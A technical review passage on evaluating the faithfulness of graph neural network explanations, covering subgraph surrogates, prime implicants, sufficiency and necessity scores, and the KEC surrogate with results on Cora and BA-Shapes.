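Both toy models perturb the full graph first and then apply the mask. This order follows from Wang and colleagues' description of the mask as an extra layer at the bottom of the network, since every input must pass through that layer. In the proof of Proposition 3.3, however, they write the surrogate's perturbed output as $F(X_s - \epsilon_X, A_s - \epsilon_A)$, which applies the mask first and then perturbs the subgraph, including the edges that the mask set to zero. Unless these edges are reset to zero, they can acquire new weights, which may be negative.

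The two procedures can give different values for the same explanation. The table shows the general unfaithfulness of the two toy explanations under each.

| Score and perturbation | Perturb, then mask | Mask, then perturb | Mask, perturb, reset negative weights to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2ab + c - d$, deletion with probability 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| $2ab + c - d$, uniform noise up to ±0.5 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.05 |
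| $2ab + \min(g,0.5)$, uniform noise up to ±0.4 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Directly perturbing the subgraph hides the fault in the first model. Edges $c$ and $d$ have weight zero in the subgraph, but noise on them changes the output by the same amount as in the full graph. In the second model, directly perturbing the subgraph creates a fault, because the model responds to $g$ when $g$'s weight is near 0 but not when it is near 1.

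Perturbing after applying the mask is a reasonable way to compare the model's behaviour around two different graphs, but it does not test the surrogate that the explanation defines, because that surrogate has no access to the removed edges. A published value is hard to interpret without knowing which procedure produced it. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (2026) raises the related issue that an explainer already perturbs the model while constructing its explanation, before it is perturbed again for evaluation.

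### Conditions for a faithful subgraph

For small changes, calculus turns the comparison into conditions that one can check. Consider edges only, with a hard mask that acts after the perturbation, and write $a_e$ for the weight of edge $e$. A subgraph reproduces both the model's output and its local behaviour if it meets three conditions:

1. **Equal output:** $F(A_s) = F(A)$.
2. **Equal response to the kept edges:** for each edge $e$ in the subgraph, $\partial F/\partial a_e$ has the same value at $A_s$ as at $A$.
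3. **No local response to the removed edges:** for each edge $e$ outside the subgraph, $\partial F/\partial a_e = 0$ at $A$.

General unfaithfulness covers only the two conditions on responses. If the perturbations of different edges are independent, with mean zero and a small variance $s^2$, then

$$\Delta(p) \approx s^2\left[\sum_{e\ \text{kept}}\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_e}(A_s) - \frac{\partial F}{\partial a_e}(A)\right)^2 + \sum_{e\ \text{removed}}\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_e}(A)\right)^2\right].$$

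The output difference $C$ does not appear. The same formula holds for features, and it assumes that no ReLU is exactly at its switching point.

The score $2ab + c - d$ fails only in its response to the removed edges, and $2ab + \min(g,0.5)$ fails only in its output. A third score, $2ab + c - ac$, shows that the condition on the kept edges is also needed, because a removed edge can change the effect of a kept one. When $a=b=1$, this score is 2 with or without $c$, and a small change in $c$ alone has no effect. But deleting $a$ lowers the full model's score by 1 and the subgraph's by 2, because $c$ then adds 1 to the full model's score.

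Matching derivatives is not enough for larger changes, as the deletion of $g$ showed. To reproduce the effects of these changes, the difference between the model's output and the surrogate's must be the same on every graph in the neighbourhood. If the outputs must also match, that difference must be zero.

These conditions also bear on Wang and colleagues' conjecture that subgraphs may be more faithful when the model is less nonlinear, for instance early in training. But linearity alone does not make a subgraph faithful. For one linear layer that sums its messages, He and colleagues prove that GNNExplainer's mutual information objective is highest when the subgraph keeps every edge with a positive contribution and drops every edge with a negative one. With contributions of 3, 1 and $-2$, the full graph's score is 2, while the subgraph's is 4. If each edge disappears with probability 0.5,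 the subgraph's unfaithfulness is 2, while the gradient, which is exact for a linear model, has an unfaithfulness of 0. In a linear model, a subgraph is locally faithful only if every edge it leaves out has zero weight in the score.

The condition on removed edges is therefore the hardest one for a small explanation to meet. If an explanation keeps 10 edges out of 100, the score must be locally flat in each of the other 90. Inactive ReLUs can make it flat. If $F$ is a probability, a confident prediction can too, because changes in the logits then barely change $F$.

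## Proofs about when a subgraph is enough

Requiring the subgraph to get the same scores as the full graph is demanding, and for some purposes the same label is enough. Several groups have defined this weaker requirement exactly and proved results about their definitions. The definitions differ mainly in which inputs must keep the label: the subgraph alone, most inputs that contain it, or all inputs that contain it.

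We can compare them using a simple classifier that labels a graph positive if it has more red nodes than blue ones. The graph to explain has three red nodes and two blue nodes, and its edges don't affect the label.

### The smallest subgraph with the same label

*Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues, 2025) calls a subgraph $R$ of $G$ a trivial explanation if it gets the same label as $G$ and no smaller subgraph of $G$ does. In the example, any single red node is a trivial explanation, since one red node outnumbers zero blue ones.

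A single red node is also the trivial explanation for a different classifier, which labels a graph positive if any node is red. The two classifiers have the same trivial explanations on every graph that both label positive. So nobody could tell which classifier is in use from these explanations, however many they had, even though the two disagree about a graph with one red node and two blue ones.

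Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues prove the general point with another pair of classifiers, "the graph has an edge" and "every node has an edge". For both, any single edge is a trivial explanation of a positive label, and any single node is a trivial explanation of a negative one. If a graph has three nodes and one edge, the second classifier labels it negative because one node is isolated, but each of the three nodes is a trivial explanation, including the two that have an edge.

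Training can push a model towards trivial explanations. A self-explainable GNN has one part that selects a subgraph and another that predicts from it, and the training loss often combines the prediction error with a penalty on the subgraph's size. For several popular designs, Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest exactly when every selected subgraph is a trivial explanation. They assume that the model makes no mistakes, that it uses hard masks, and that its predicting part would label every graph correctly, including fragments. However, trained models make errors and often use soft masks, and a fragment such as half a molecule may not have a correct label.

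### Sufficiency when the rest of the input is random

Running a model on a subgraph alone requires choosing a value for everything else, usually zero. The label may then depend more on that choice than on the subgraph. Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Zorro* with a model that outputs 1 if the feature values of four nodes add up to at least zero. An empty explanation sets all four values to zero, so the sum is zero and the model outputs 1. This reproduces the label, but changing one of the four values to −1 changes the label.

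Trained GNNs show the same effect. Funke and colleagues tested four architectures on three citation networks and found that the empty explanation kept the predicted class for 11 to 50 per cent of nodes, about as often as gradient-based explanations did.

They therefore fill in the rest of the input at random. Let $M$ be a mask with a 1 for each feature value in the explanation $S$ and a 0 elsewhere, and let $Z$ be a matrix of random values. They define

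$$\text{RDT-Fidelity}(S) = P_Z\bigl[\Phi(M \odot X + (1-M)\odot Z) = \Phi(X)\bigr],$$

where $\Phi$ here stands for the predicted class. RDT refers to rate-distortion theory, the part of information theory that deals with how far one can compress a message at a given loss of accuracy. Finding the smallest explanation above a given value is NP-hard, so their method, Zorro, builds one greedily. At each step it adds the node or feature that raises the probability most, and it stops at a threshold of 0.85 or 0.98.

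In the red and blue example, suppose that each unselected node is equally likely to become red or blue. If the explanation fixes one red node, the label stays positive when at least two of the other four nodes are red, which has a probability of 0.69. With two fixed red nodes the probability is 0.875, and with three it is 1. Two red nodes are therefore enough for the lower threshold, but all three are needed for the higher one.

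Funke and colleagues estimate each probability from 100 random draws, which is few for a threshold of 0.98. An explanation with a true probability of 0.95 reaches 0.98 in about 12 per cent of estimates, and the search tries many candidates. They also define the stability of an explanation as $1/(1+\text{Var})$, where Var is the variance of a variable that is 1 when the class stays the same and 0 otherwise. This equals $1/(1+p(1-p))$ for an RDT-Fidelity of $p$, so it never falls below 0.8. As they point out, an explanation that never keeps the class also has the maximum stability of 1.

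Zorro randomises only features and keeps every edge. A high value therefore means that the randomised features hardly affect the predicted class, but the class may still depend on edges that a user would regard as outside the explanation.

### Prime implicants

Under the strictest of these definitions, a subgraph $R$ is a prime implicant explanation if every graph $R'$ with $R \subseteq R' \subseteq G$ gets the same label as $G$, and no smaller part of $R$ has this property. The term comes from logic, where the prime implicants of the formula "($x$ and $y$) or not $z$" are "$x$ and $y$" and "not $z$". Each guarantees that the formula is true, but would not if any part of it were removed.

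One red node is not a prime implicant of the red and blue example, because adding back both blue nodes gives one red node and two blue ones. Two red nodes fail as well, because adding back the blue nodes produces a tie. The only prime implicant is the set of all three red nodes. For the classifier "some node is red", each red node is a prime implicant by itself, so prime implicants do distinguish the two classifiers.

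| Red nodes kept | Label on these nodes alone | Probability of a positive label with the other colours random | Positive whatever one adds back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negative | 0.50 | No |
| 1 | Positive | 0.69 | No |
| 2 | Positive | 0.875 | No |
| 3 | Positive | 1 | Yes |

Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues prove that a trivial explanation is also a prime implicant when the label depends on whether the graph contains a certain motif, such as a five-node ring. The smallest subgraph with a positive label is then one copy of the motif, and adding more of the graph cannot remove that copy.

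They state this result more broadly, for any condition of the form "there are nodes $x_1, \dots, x_k$ such that ...", but this fails if a subgraph may omit edges, because the condition may require an edge to be absent. For example, the path *a*–*b*–*c* meets the condition "two nodes have no edge between them" because *a* and *c* are not joined. The nodes *a* and *b* without their edge form a smallest subgraph that also meets it, but restoring the edge changes that subgraph's label. The theorem holds for conditions that only require things to be present. A trained GNN may not follow such a condition even if its training labels do, because its output can also depend on the number of motifs or on evidence for the other class.

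Some sufficiency and necessity scores average over random deletions. If every combination of deletions has some chance of occurring, an explanation has a perfect sufficiency score exactly when it contains a prime implicant, and a necessity score above zero exactly when it overlaps every prime implicant of the graph. Naming only one of two interchangeable chemical groups therefore gives a necessity score of zero, because each group is a prime implicant and the explanation doesn't overlap the other one.

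The guarantee covers only pieces of the original graph. Weinbauer, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Prime Implicant Explanations for Reaction Feasibility Prediction*, point out that prime implicants in general must keep the label under every extension the domain allows, while the version for subgraphs restricts the extensions to make the search easier. In the red and blue example, not even the full graph would be enough if one could add new blue nodes, because with two more, the blue nodes would outnumber the red ones. A chemist therefore cannot use a prime implicant to learn what the model would predict if a new chemical group were added.

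### The cost of a guarantee

Prime implicants can be large. For the classifier "every node has an edge", a prime implicant must include an edge at every node, so it has at least half as many edges as the graph has nodes. Prime implicants are also hard to verify, because the number of graphs to check doubles with each edge outside the candidate. For neural networks in general, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes checking a single candidate as NP-complete, and finding a minimal explanation takes a number of checks proportional to the input size.

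The check is easy for a linear model. A simple graph convolution (SGC) network is a GCN without the nonlinear functions between layers, so its scores are linear in the node features. Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, explain its predictions on graphs where each feature records whether a word is present. Let $\delta_i$ be the amount that word $i$ at a particular node contributes to the lead of the predicted class over a rival. If the explanation $S$ fixes some of the words and any of the others may disappear, the smallest possible lead is

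$$\sum_{i \in S} \delta_i + \sum_{i \notin S} \min(0, \delta_i).$$

In the worst case, the input loses every unselected word that helps the predicted class and keeps every one that hurts it. $S$ is sufficient if the predicted class's lead over every rival is still at least zero. To find a minimal $S$, Cavalcante and Rocha start with all the words and try to drop them one at a time. The total computation grows with the square of the number of words.

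Suppose there is one rival and four words contribute 5, 3, 1 and −2. The word worth 5 is sufficient alone, since the worst case leaves a lead of 3. The word worth 3 is also sufficient alone, with a worst-case lead of 1. If the procedure tries to drop the 5 first, it succeeds and ends with only the 3. The result is minimal in that no more words can be removed, but it depends on the order in which the procedure tries to drop words and may omit the most influential one.

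This guarantee is exact, but it covers only a linear model on a fixed graph. If the SGC imitates a more complex GNN, the guarantee still applies only to the SGC.

Weinbauer and colleagues computed prime implicants for a GNN that predicts whether a chemical reaction is feasible. Chemistry narrows the search because an explanation must be connected and contain all the bonds that change in the reaction. Their algorithm starts from the full graph and tries progressively smaller subgraphs. When a subgraph gets a different label from the full graph, the algorithm discards every subgraph inside it, since each of those can be extended to the one with the different label. This works for small reactions but remains intractable in general.

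Experts rated 179 of these explanations. The explanations consistently contained the true chemical reason, but often included extra atoms and bonds. These extras do not necessarily mean the method failed, because a prime implicant describes what the model needs to keep its label, which may be more than the chemistry requires.

### When only the whole graph is enough

A prime implicant must preserve the label but not the probability. Suppose the red and blue classifier gives a positive label the probability $\sigma(r-b)$, where $r$ and $b$ are the numbers of red and blue nodes. The probability is 0.73 on the full graph and 0.95 on the three red nodes alone.

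In *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) call an explanation strictly sufficient if no change outside it alters the output at all, strictly necessary if every change inside it alters the output, and strictly faithful if it is both. They prove that a strictly faithful explanation of an injective GNN is uninformative.

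A GNN is injective if different inputs always produce different outputs. The proof also assumes a task with two classes, perturbations that alter or delete parts of the graph but add nothing, and a comparison of probabilities instead of labels. For node classification, messages must travel only between neighbours. The argument then takes three steps:

1. Everything that can send a message to the prediction in time affects the output, because the model is injective.
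2. If an explanation leaves out any of this, one can change the omitted part and thereby change the output, so the explanation is not strictly sufficient.
3. The only remaining candidate is the whole region that the model uses. It is strictly sufficient because nothing outside it reaches the prediction, and strictly necessary because every change inside it alters the output.

This region is the entire graph in graph classification, and the neighbourhood within *L* hops in node classification with *L* layers. Neither region depends on the trained weights, so two models with opposite predictions would get the same explanation.

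Injectivity is a strong assumption for a trained model. Some architectures lack it by design. For example, a layer that averages its messages gives the same output for one neighbour as for two identical ones. Others can lose it in training, because a ReLU outputs zero for every negative input. The mapping to the final probability, which is a single number, also has to be injective, not just the mapping to the node vectors. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues themselves cite doubts about whether a GNN classifier can learn to be injective.

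However, the proof counts even a change of 0.000001 in the probability as a failure. A model that is only roughly injective will respond slightly to most of its input, so a small subgraph will rarely reproduce its output exactly under every perturbation. It could still come within 0.01, and Azzolin, Longa and colleagues mention the option of accepting smaller explanations that are faithful enough. The result also does not apply to labels, because the three red nodes keep the label whichever other nodes are deleted, whether or not the model is injective.

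The result may not apply to models built from separate modules, because they discard information by design. In a self-explainable GNN, a detector selects a subgraph and a classifier receives only that subgraph. If the detector selects the same subgraph however the rest of the graph changes, the mask is hard, and the classifier uses the subgraph's original features, then no change outside the subgraph can affect the classifier's input. The subgraph is therefore strictly sufficient even though it is small. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues add that it is also strictly necessary if the classifier is injective.

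The argument for necessity is incomplete. If a graph contains two identical houses and the detector selects one, deleting that house may make the detector select the other. The classifier then receives an identical input and gives the same output. Necessity therefore also requires that the detector have no equivalent subgraph to select instead. Stability is also hard to achieve, and Azzolin, Longa and colleagues describe their construction as more a conceptual blueprint than an actual design.

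### Different perturbations give different scores

Practical scores test only some of the possible changes. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues show that most of them fit one formula for the sufficiency of an explanation $R$:

$$\text{Suf}(R) = \mathbb{E}_{G' \sim p_R}\bigl[d(\Phi(G), \Phi(G'))\bigr].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the model's output, $p_R$ is a distribution over graphs that contain $R$, and $d$ measures the distance between two outputs. A low value is good. Fid- corresponds to a $p_R$ that always deletes everything outside $R$, while other scores set features to zero or delete edges at random.

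They prove that these scores are not interchangeable. Suppose an explanation is perfect under one distribution, but some other graph that contains it gets a very different output. A second distribution that puts all its probability on that graph gives the explanation the worst score the graph allows. In the red and blue example, one red node has a perfect score if the test deletes every other node, and the worst possible score if the test always adds back both blue nodes and nothing else. The proof shows that such disagreements can occur, but not how common they are.

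Azzolin, Longa and colleagues scored three modular GNNs (LECI, GSAT and CIGA) on three datasets under two types of perturbation. One type only deleted random edges, and the other also replaced everything outside the explanation with the corresponding part of another graph. Each dataset had one test set similar to the training data and one that differed from it, which gives six comparisons between the perturbation types. The ranking of the three models changed in two of the six, both on Motif2, a synthetic dataset whose labels depend on planted motifs.

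On the Motif2 graphs that resembled the training data, LECI scored 81 and GSAT 78 under the first type of perturbation (higher is better). Under the second type, GSAT scored 84 and LECI 82. These gaps are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the change in ranking is weak evidence. The effect on the scores themselves is clearer, since CIGA's rose from 55 to 70 on one test set when only the perturbation changed. That is reason enough not to compare published scores that use different perturbations.

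The choice of $d$ matters too, since a distance that looks only at the predicted class misses changes among the other classes.

A more systematic fault of some necessity scores is that they do not penalise irrelevant edges. Suppose an explanation contains two relevant edges, and the test deletes each of its edges with probability 0.3. The chance of deleting at least one relevant edge is 0.51, however many irrelevant edges the explanation contains. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues propose deleting a fixed number of edges instead. If the test deletes one edge, it deletes a relevant edge half the time when the explanation has four edges, and a fifth of the time when it has ten.

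They tested this by enlarging GSAT's explanations on Motif2 from 30 to 90 per cent of the edges. The score based on independent deletions rose from 18 to 21, while the score based on a fixed number of deletions fell from 54 to 34.

### Explainable tasks and explainable classifiers

All of these definitions concern a single prediction. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, instead ask whether small subgraphs carry the relevant information across a whole distribution of graphs. Let $Y$ be the true label of a random graph $G$, and let $\Psi$ be a rule that selects a subgraph from each graph. A task is $(s,\kappa)$-explainable if some rule satisfies

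$$I(Y; G \mid \mathbb{1}_{\Psi(G)}) \le \kappa \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\,|\Psi(G)| \le s.$$

The first quantity, a conditional mutual information, measures how much information the rest of the graph adds about the label, given that the graph contains the selected subgraph. The second is the average number of edges selected. A classifier is $(s,\zeta)$-explainable if the same conditions hold with $\kappa$ replaced by $\zeta$ and $Y$ replaced by $\hat{Y}$, a label drawn from the classifier's output probabilities.

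Neither definition involves running the model on the selected subgraph alone. Suppose a classifier recognises houses perfectly in every graph the data can produce, but mislabels a house in isolation, which never occurs in the data. The classifier can still be perfectly explainable in this sense. Its explanation is enough for someone to guess the model's output on real graphs, but it fails as a surrogate.

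An explainable task and an explainable classifier do not imply each other. A classifier that ignores its input is explainable on any task, because no part of the graph affects its output. Theorem 1 connects the two for accurate classifiers. If a classifier has an error rate of at most $\epsilon$ and is $(s,\zeta)$-explainable, the task is $(s,\kappa')$-explainable with

$$\kappa' \le \zeta + h_b(\epsilon) + \epsilon \log(|\mathcal{Y}|-1),$$

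where $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of classes and $h_b(\epsilon)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $\epsilon$. The rest of the graph can reveal at most $\zeta$ about the prediction. Beyond that, it can reveal only what remains uncertain about the true label once one knows the prediction, and Fano's inequality limits this to the last two terms. For a perfectly explainable classifier with two classes, the bound is 0.08 bits at an error rate of 1 per cent and 0.47 bits at 10 per cent, out of a maximum of 1 bit.

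The theorem relies on Condition 1, which states that if a graph $g'$ contains the explanation of $g$, then $g'$ must have that same explanation:

$$\Psi(g) \subseteq g' \;\Rightarrow\; \Psi(g') = \Psi(g).$$

BA-2Motifs satisfies this condition because each graph contains either a house or a ring. Zheng and colleagues state that MUTAG does too, but this is doubtful if both NO₂ and NH₂ count as explanations. A molecule with both groups would need each to be its only explanation, which is impossible. The condition also excludes explanations based on the absence of something. Such an explanation is an empty subgraph, which every graph contains, so if one graph has it as its explanation, all of them must. Even the red and blue classifier violates the condition if larger graphs can occur. A graph with the same three red nodes and four blue ones contains the original explanation but has a negative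 label.

The other half of the theorem covers only tasks with two classes. If such a task is explainable under Condition 1, so is every classifier whose error rate is close enough to the Bayes error rate, $\epsilon^*$, which is the lowest that any classifier could achieve. For a perfectly explainable task with $\epsilon^* = 0.01$ and a classifier with an error rate of 0.02, the theorem limits how much information the rest of the graph can give about the prediction to about a fifth of the maximum. If $\epsilon^*$ is instead 0.10 and the error rate is 0.11, the theorem guarantees almost nothing, because the limit is at least 98 per cent of the maximum.

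The excess error $\delta$ of the classifier must also lie strictly between 0 and $9\epsilon^* - e_{\max}$, where $e_{\max}$ is a bound on the error of the best classifier that uses only the explanation. This range is empty if the Bayes error rate is zero, as it is in BA-2Motifs, where the motif determines the label. This half of the theorem as stated therefore does not apply to one of the datasets that best fit Condition 1. On real molecules the Bayes error rate is unknown, so there is no way to check whether a trained GNN is close enough to it.

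## Measurements of local behaviour around an input

General unfaithfulness compares changes in two outputs, so measuring it means running the model and the surrogate on many altered copies of one graph. Wang and colleagues were the first to do this for subgraph explanations. An earlier measure came close. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, also perturbed a node's surroundings, but they averaged the gap between the outputs themselves:

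$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{K}|}\sum_{u' \in \mathcal{K}} \bigl\lVert f(G_{u'}) - f(t(E_u, G_{u'})) \bigr\rVert_2.$$

Here $\mathcal{K}$ contains the node $u$ and its perturbed copies, $f$ gives the class probabilities, and $t$ applies the mask of the explanation $E_u$. An explanation whose output differs from the full model's by the same amount on every copy scores badly on this measure but perfectly on general unfaithfulness.

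In tests on nine real datasets, Agarwal and colleagues found that randomly chosen edges often did as well as published explainers, and that gradient methods did poorly. Wang and colleagues, however, found gradients to be among the most faithful explanations. Agarwal and colleagues turn every explanation into a mask of zeros and ones and run the model on what remains, whereas Wang and colleagues use the gradient directly to predict how much the output will change. The two results are compatible because a gradient can predict small changes well and still do poorly at identifying which edges to keep.

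*L2XGNN* (2022) objects that the earlier kind of test can penalise an explanation for edges that did not exist when the explainer made it. The test often perturbs a graph by swapping edges, for example replacing (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) with (*a*, *c*) and (*b*, *d*). The mask has no entry for the new edges, so they appear in the full graph but not in the masked one. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by changing only the weights of existing edges.

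### Models, nodes and perturbations

Wang and colleagues explained GCNs on three datasets. The models for Cora and Citeseer, another citation network, had two layers and test accuracies of 80.4 and 64.1 per cent. The model for BA-Shapes had three layers and an accuracy of 94 per cent. They took every fifth node from the first 1,000 in each citation network, which gives 200 nodes per network. They also took every fifth node between numbers 400 and 700 in BA-Shapes, which gives 60, although they also state the number as 80.

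For each node they drew 500 perturbations from each of these distributions:

- **Edge noise** adds a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5 to every edge weight and resets negative weights to zero.
- **Deletion** removes each edge with probability 0.5.
- **Feature noise** shifts each feature by up to a fifth of the range of feature values. They left this out for BA-Shapes, where all nodes have the same features.

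The KEC paper tested a hard form of GNNExplainer, which dropped every edge with a mask value below 0.5, and a soft form, which kept the fractional weights. For PGExplainer, it kept the top 13.5 per cent of edges. It left out SubgraphX because that method took more than ten minutes per node on Cora. The linear explanations were the saliency map, integrated gradients, and a least-squares fit to 200 perturbations. KEC, the paper's own method, is a nonlinear surrogate also fitted to 200 perturbations.

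The table gives the average general unfaithfulness; lower is better.

| Explanation | Cora, edge noise | Cora, deletion | BA-Shapes, edge noise | BA-Shapes, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer, hard | 3.81 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 1.29 |
| GNNExplainer, soft | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 1.35 |
| PGExplainer | 1.35 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| Saliency map | 0.00073 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 1.57 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.59 | 6.49 |
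| Linear fit | 0.0023 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| KEC | 0.00043 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.50 |

### Gradients for small changes, masks for deletions

Under edge noise on Cora, the saliency map predicted the model's response far better than any subgraph did. Its typical error, after taking square roots, was about 0.03 in the model's score, compared with 1.95 for hard GNNExplainer. Under deletion, its typical error rose to about 0.6, while the soft mask's was 0.33. This increase would be expected because a gradient describes the model at a single point, and deletion moves an edge weight all the way from 1 to 0.

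Integrated gradients did badly when the averaging started from a graph with no edges. Starting from a random adjacency matrix instead lowered the score on Cora from 0.21 to 0.004 under edge noise. Wang and colleagues suggest that an empty graph is too far from any meaningful input. Graphs have no obvious equivalent of the all-black image, which is a natural starting point for pictures.

The score of 3.81 for hard GNNExplainer is suspicious. Deleting half the edges is a larger change than adding noise to them, and the linear explanations all scored worse under deletion. But hard GNNExplainer scored better under deletion than under noise, going from 3.81 to 0.53 on Cora and from 3.25 to 0.60 on Citeseer. The order of masking and perturbing could explain this. If Wang and colleagues masked the graph before adding noise, each removed edge would have come back with an average weight of 0.125,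 because the reset cuts off only negative values. Hundreds of such edges could change the subgraph's output substantially. They do not state which order they used, and deletion cannot bring an edge back, so the deletion scores are the safer basis for comparing hard and soft masks.

On Cora, the hard mask's deletion score was still about five times the soft mask's. The soft mask keeps edges with low mask values at reduced weight, while the hard mask drops them. Wang and colleagues conclude that these edges are not noise. The model responds to them, even though they may not be enough to decide the class, and a surrogate without them does not reproduce that response.

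The gap between soft and hard masks nearly disappears on BA-Shapes, where they scored 1.35 and 1.29 under deletion, and 0.28 and 0.26 under edge noise. Testing only on this synthetic dataset would suggest that dropping low-scoring edges is harmless.

The soft mask has an unfair advantage because it is not a small explanation. A mask with every value at 1 is the full graph and would score zero, so a soft mask gets a better score by removing little. Wang and colleagues did not compare explanations of equal size.

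A proof by He and colleagues helps explain why GNNExplainer's masks reproduce local behaviour poorly. It extends their result for one linear layer to deeper two-class GNNs that sum their messages. If the gradient for an edge has the same sign at every weight between 0 and 1, the mask value that maximises GNNExplainer's objective is 1 for a positive gradient and 0 for a negative one. The mask therefore depends on the gradient's sign but not its size. Edges with gradients of 3 and 0.01 both get a 1, while an edge with a gradient of −3 gets a 0, although the model is as sensitive to it as to the first. The proof leaves out the size and entropy penalties, but He and colleagues found that the sign condition often holds in trained models.

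### The missing yardstick

The scores alone are not enough to judge how much of the model's response each surrogate captures. Wang and colleagues do not report the mean squared change in the model's output, which is the score a surrogate would get by always predicting no change. A score of 0.38 would be excellent if that figure were 10, but the explanation would be nearly useless if it were 0.4.

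*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review that covers local surrogates in general, recommends stating the neighbourhood and reporting the goodness of fit with a local version of $R^2$. This is 1 minus the ratio of the surrogate's squared error to the spread of the model's outputs around their mean, with points close to the input weighted more heavily. A value of 1 means a perfect fit, and 0 means the surrogate fits no better than a constant. Dividing general unfaithfulness by the model's mean squared change would give a similar scale for changes and make scores comparable between models with large and small logits.

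### KEC: a surrogate built from walks

The output of a GCN contains products of edge weights, which linear edge scores cannot represent. Wang and colleagues therefore built a surrogate that contains such products but none of the ReLUs. They call it *k*-hop Explanation with a Convolutional Core, or KEC:

$$p(X,A) = \sum_{k=1}^{M} e_v^{\top} N(A^k)\, X\, w_k.$$

Here $M$ is the number of graph convolution layers, $e_v$ picks out the target node, $N$ normalises by degree as in a GCN, and $w_k$ contains one adjustable weight per feature. To get the entry of $A^k$ for nodes *i* and *j*, multiply the edge weights along each walk of *k* steps between them, then add up the products. In the earlier example, where *u* reaches *v* through *w* over edges of weight $a$ and $b$, the entry of $A^2$ for *u* and *v* is $ab$.

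KEC is nonlinear in the edges but linear in its own weights, so least squares can fit it:

1. Perturb the graph and record the change $\delta F$ in the model's score.
2. For each *k*, compute the change in $e_v^{\top}N(A^k)X$ under the same perturbation, and stack these changes into one vector $\phi$.
3. After many perturbations, solve for the weights that best predict $\delta F$ from $\phi$:

$$W^{*} = \bigl(\mathbb{E}[\phi\phi^{\top}]\bigr)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\phi\,\delta F].$$

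KEC is thus designed to match local changes, and nothing ties its output to the model's output. It requires inverting a matrix with $M \times d$ rows, where $d$ is the number of features, which gives 2,866 rows for Cora. The matrix is nearly singular, so Wang and colleagues discard the directions with singular values below 0.0001. A linear fit to both features and edges would need a row for every feature of every node and another for every edge. A linear fit to edges alone is a smaller problem than KEC's, with about 415 rows on Cora, based on Wang and colleagues' count of edges in the three-hop region.

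On one graphics processor, KEC took 0.03 seconds per Cora node, the linear fit took 0.01 and GNNExplainer took 0.50.

The unfaithfulness scores apply to the function $p$, but the user sees importance scores, which Wang and colleagues compute by taking the gradient of $p$ with respect to the edges and features. This again gives one number per edge, which cannot show how edges act together, as the example of $2ab$ showed. The function may therefore be faithful under deletion even when the displayed scores are not.

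### Where KEC gains and where it loses

KEC has the lowest scores on Cora and Citeseer when only features or only edges change. On Cora, its advantage over the saliency map is less than a factor of two under edge noise but about a factor of six under deletion, as the argument about products predicts. Products of edge weights did not help on BA-Shapes, where KEC ties with the linear fit under edge noise and does worse under deletion (0.50 against 0.33).

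The linear fit on Cora did not find the best possible linear scores, so the comparison with it is less informative than it looks. A saliency map is itself linear, so the best linear scores must be at least as faithful. But under edge noise the fit scored 0.0023 and the saliency map 0.00073, where lower is more faithful. This is unsurprising, because the fit used 200 perturbations for about 415 edges.

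The feature-noise results support the same conclusion. When the graph is fixed, KEC is linear in the features, so every KEC surrogate is a special case of the general linear function. Yet on Cora, KEC scored 0.00038 and the linear fit scored 0.09, a difference that nonlinearity cannot explain. KEC applies the same feature weights to all nodes at a given distance, which probably makes it easier to fit.

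When features and edges changed together, KEC did worse than the saliency map in all four tests. On Cora, the scores were 0.10 and 0.02 with the smaller perturbations, and 0.42 and 0.26 with the larger ones. Wang and colleagues had already raised the number of perturbations to 3,000. They attribute the result to the large number of feature dimensions and recommend the saliency map for mixed changes when too few samples are available.

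They also varied the numbers of perturbations used to fit and test KEC. For edge noise, fitting KEC to 100 perturbations was enough to keep unfaithfulness below 0.001 on 3,000 test perturbations. For feature noise, unfaithfulness stayed low only when the test used no more perturbations than the fit. If the test perturbations were new, their number should not systematically affect the score. The fitting and test sets probably overlapped, in which case KEC's excellent scores under feature noise overstate its faithfulness. Its scores under edge noise do not depend on such an overlap.

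### Explanations during training

Wang and colleagues also saved copies of the models at several points during training and explained each copy. On both BA-Shapes and Cora, every method became less faithful as the model became more accurate. They attribute this to nonlinearity, since a model that does not yet fit the data well has simpler local behaviour.

Another explanation is the scale of the logits. Training with a cross-entropy loss tends to enlarge them, because larger logits raise the probability of the correct class, and general unfaithfulness grows with their square. Wang and colleagues did not correct for this, so the test cannot distinguish a more complex model from one with larger outputs.

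In the same test on BA-Shapes, Wang and colleagues compared each explanation with the edges of the planted houses using the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen house edge scores higher than a randomly chosen other edge. For the gradient methods and KEC, the ROC-AUC rose with the model's accuracy. For two popular explainers, soft GNNExplainer and PGExplainer, it was high even early in training, when the model still classified nodes poorly. An explainer that finds the houses before the model has learned to recognise them is probably responding to the structure of the graph.

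*Distill n' Explain* shows that a method can find most of the nodes in the known answers without using the trained model. Its baseline ranks nodes by their entries in the third power of the normalised adjacency matrix. On six synthetic datasets, including a version of BA-Shapes, it found between 90.4 and 99.9 per cent of those nodes, more than any of the five explainers did for a GCN.

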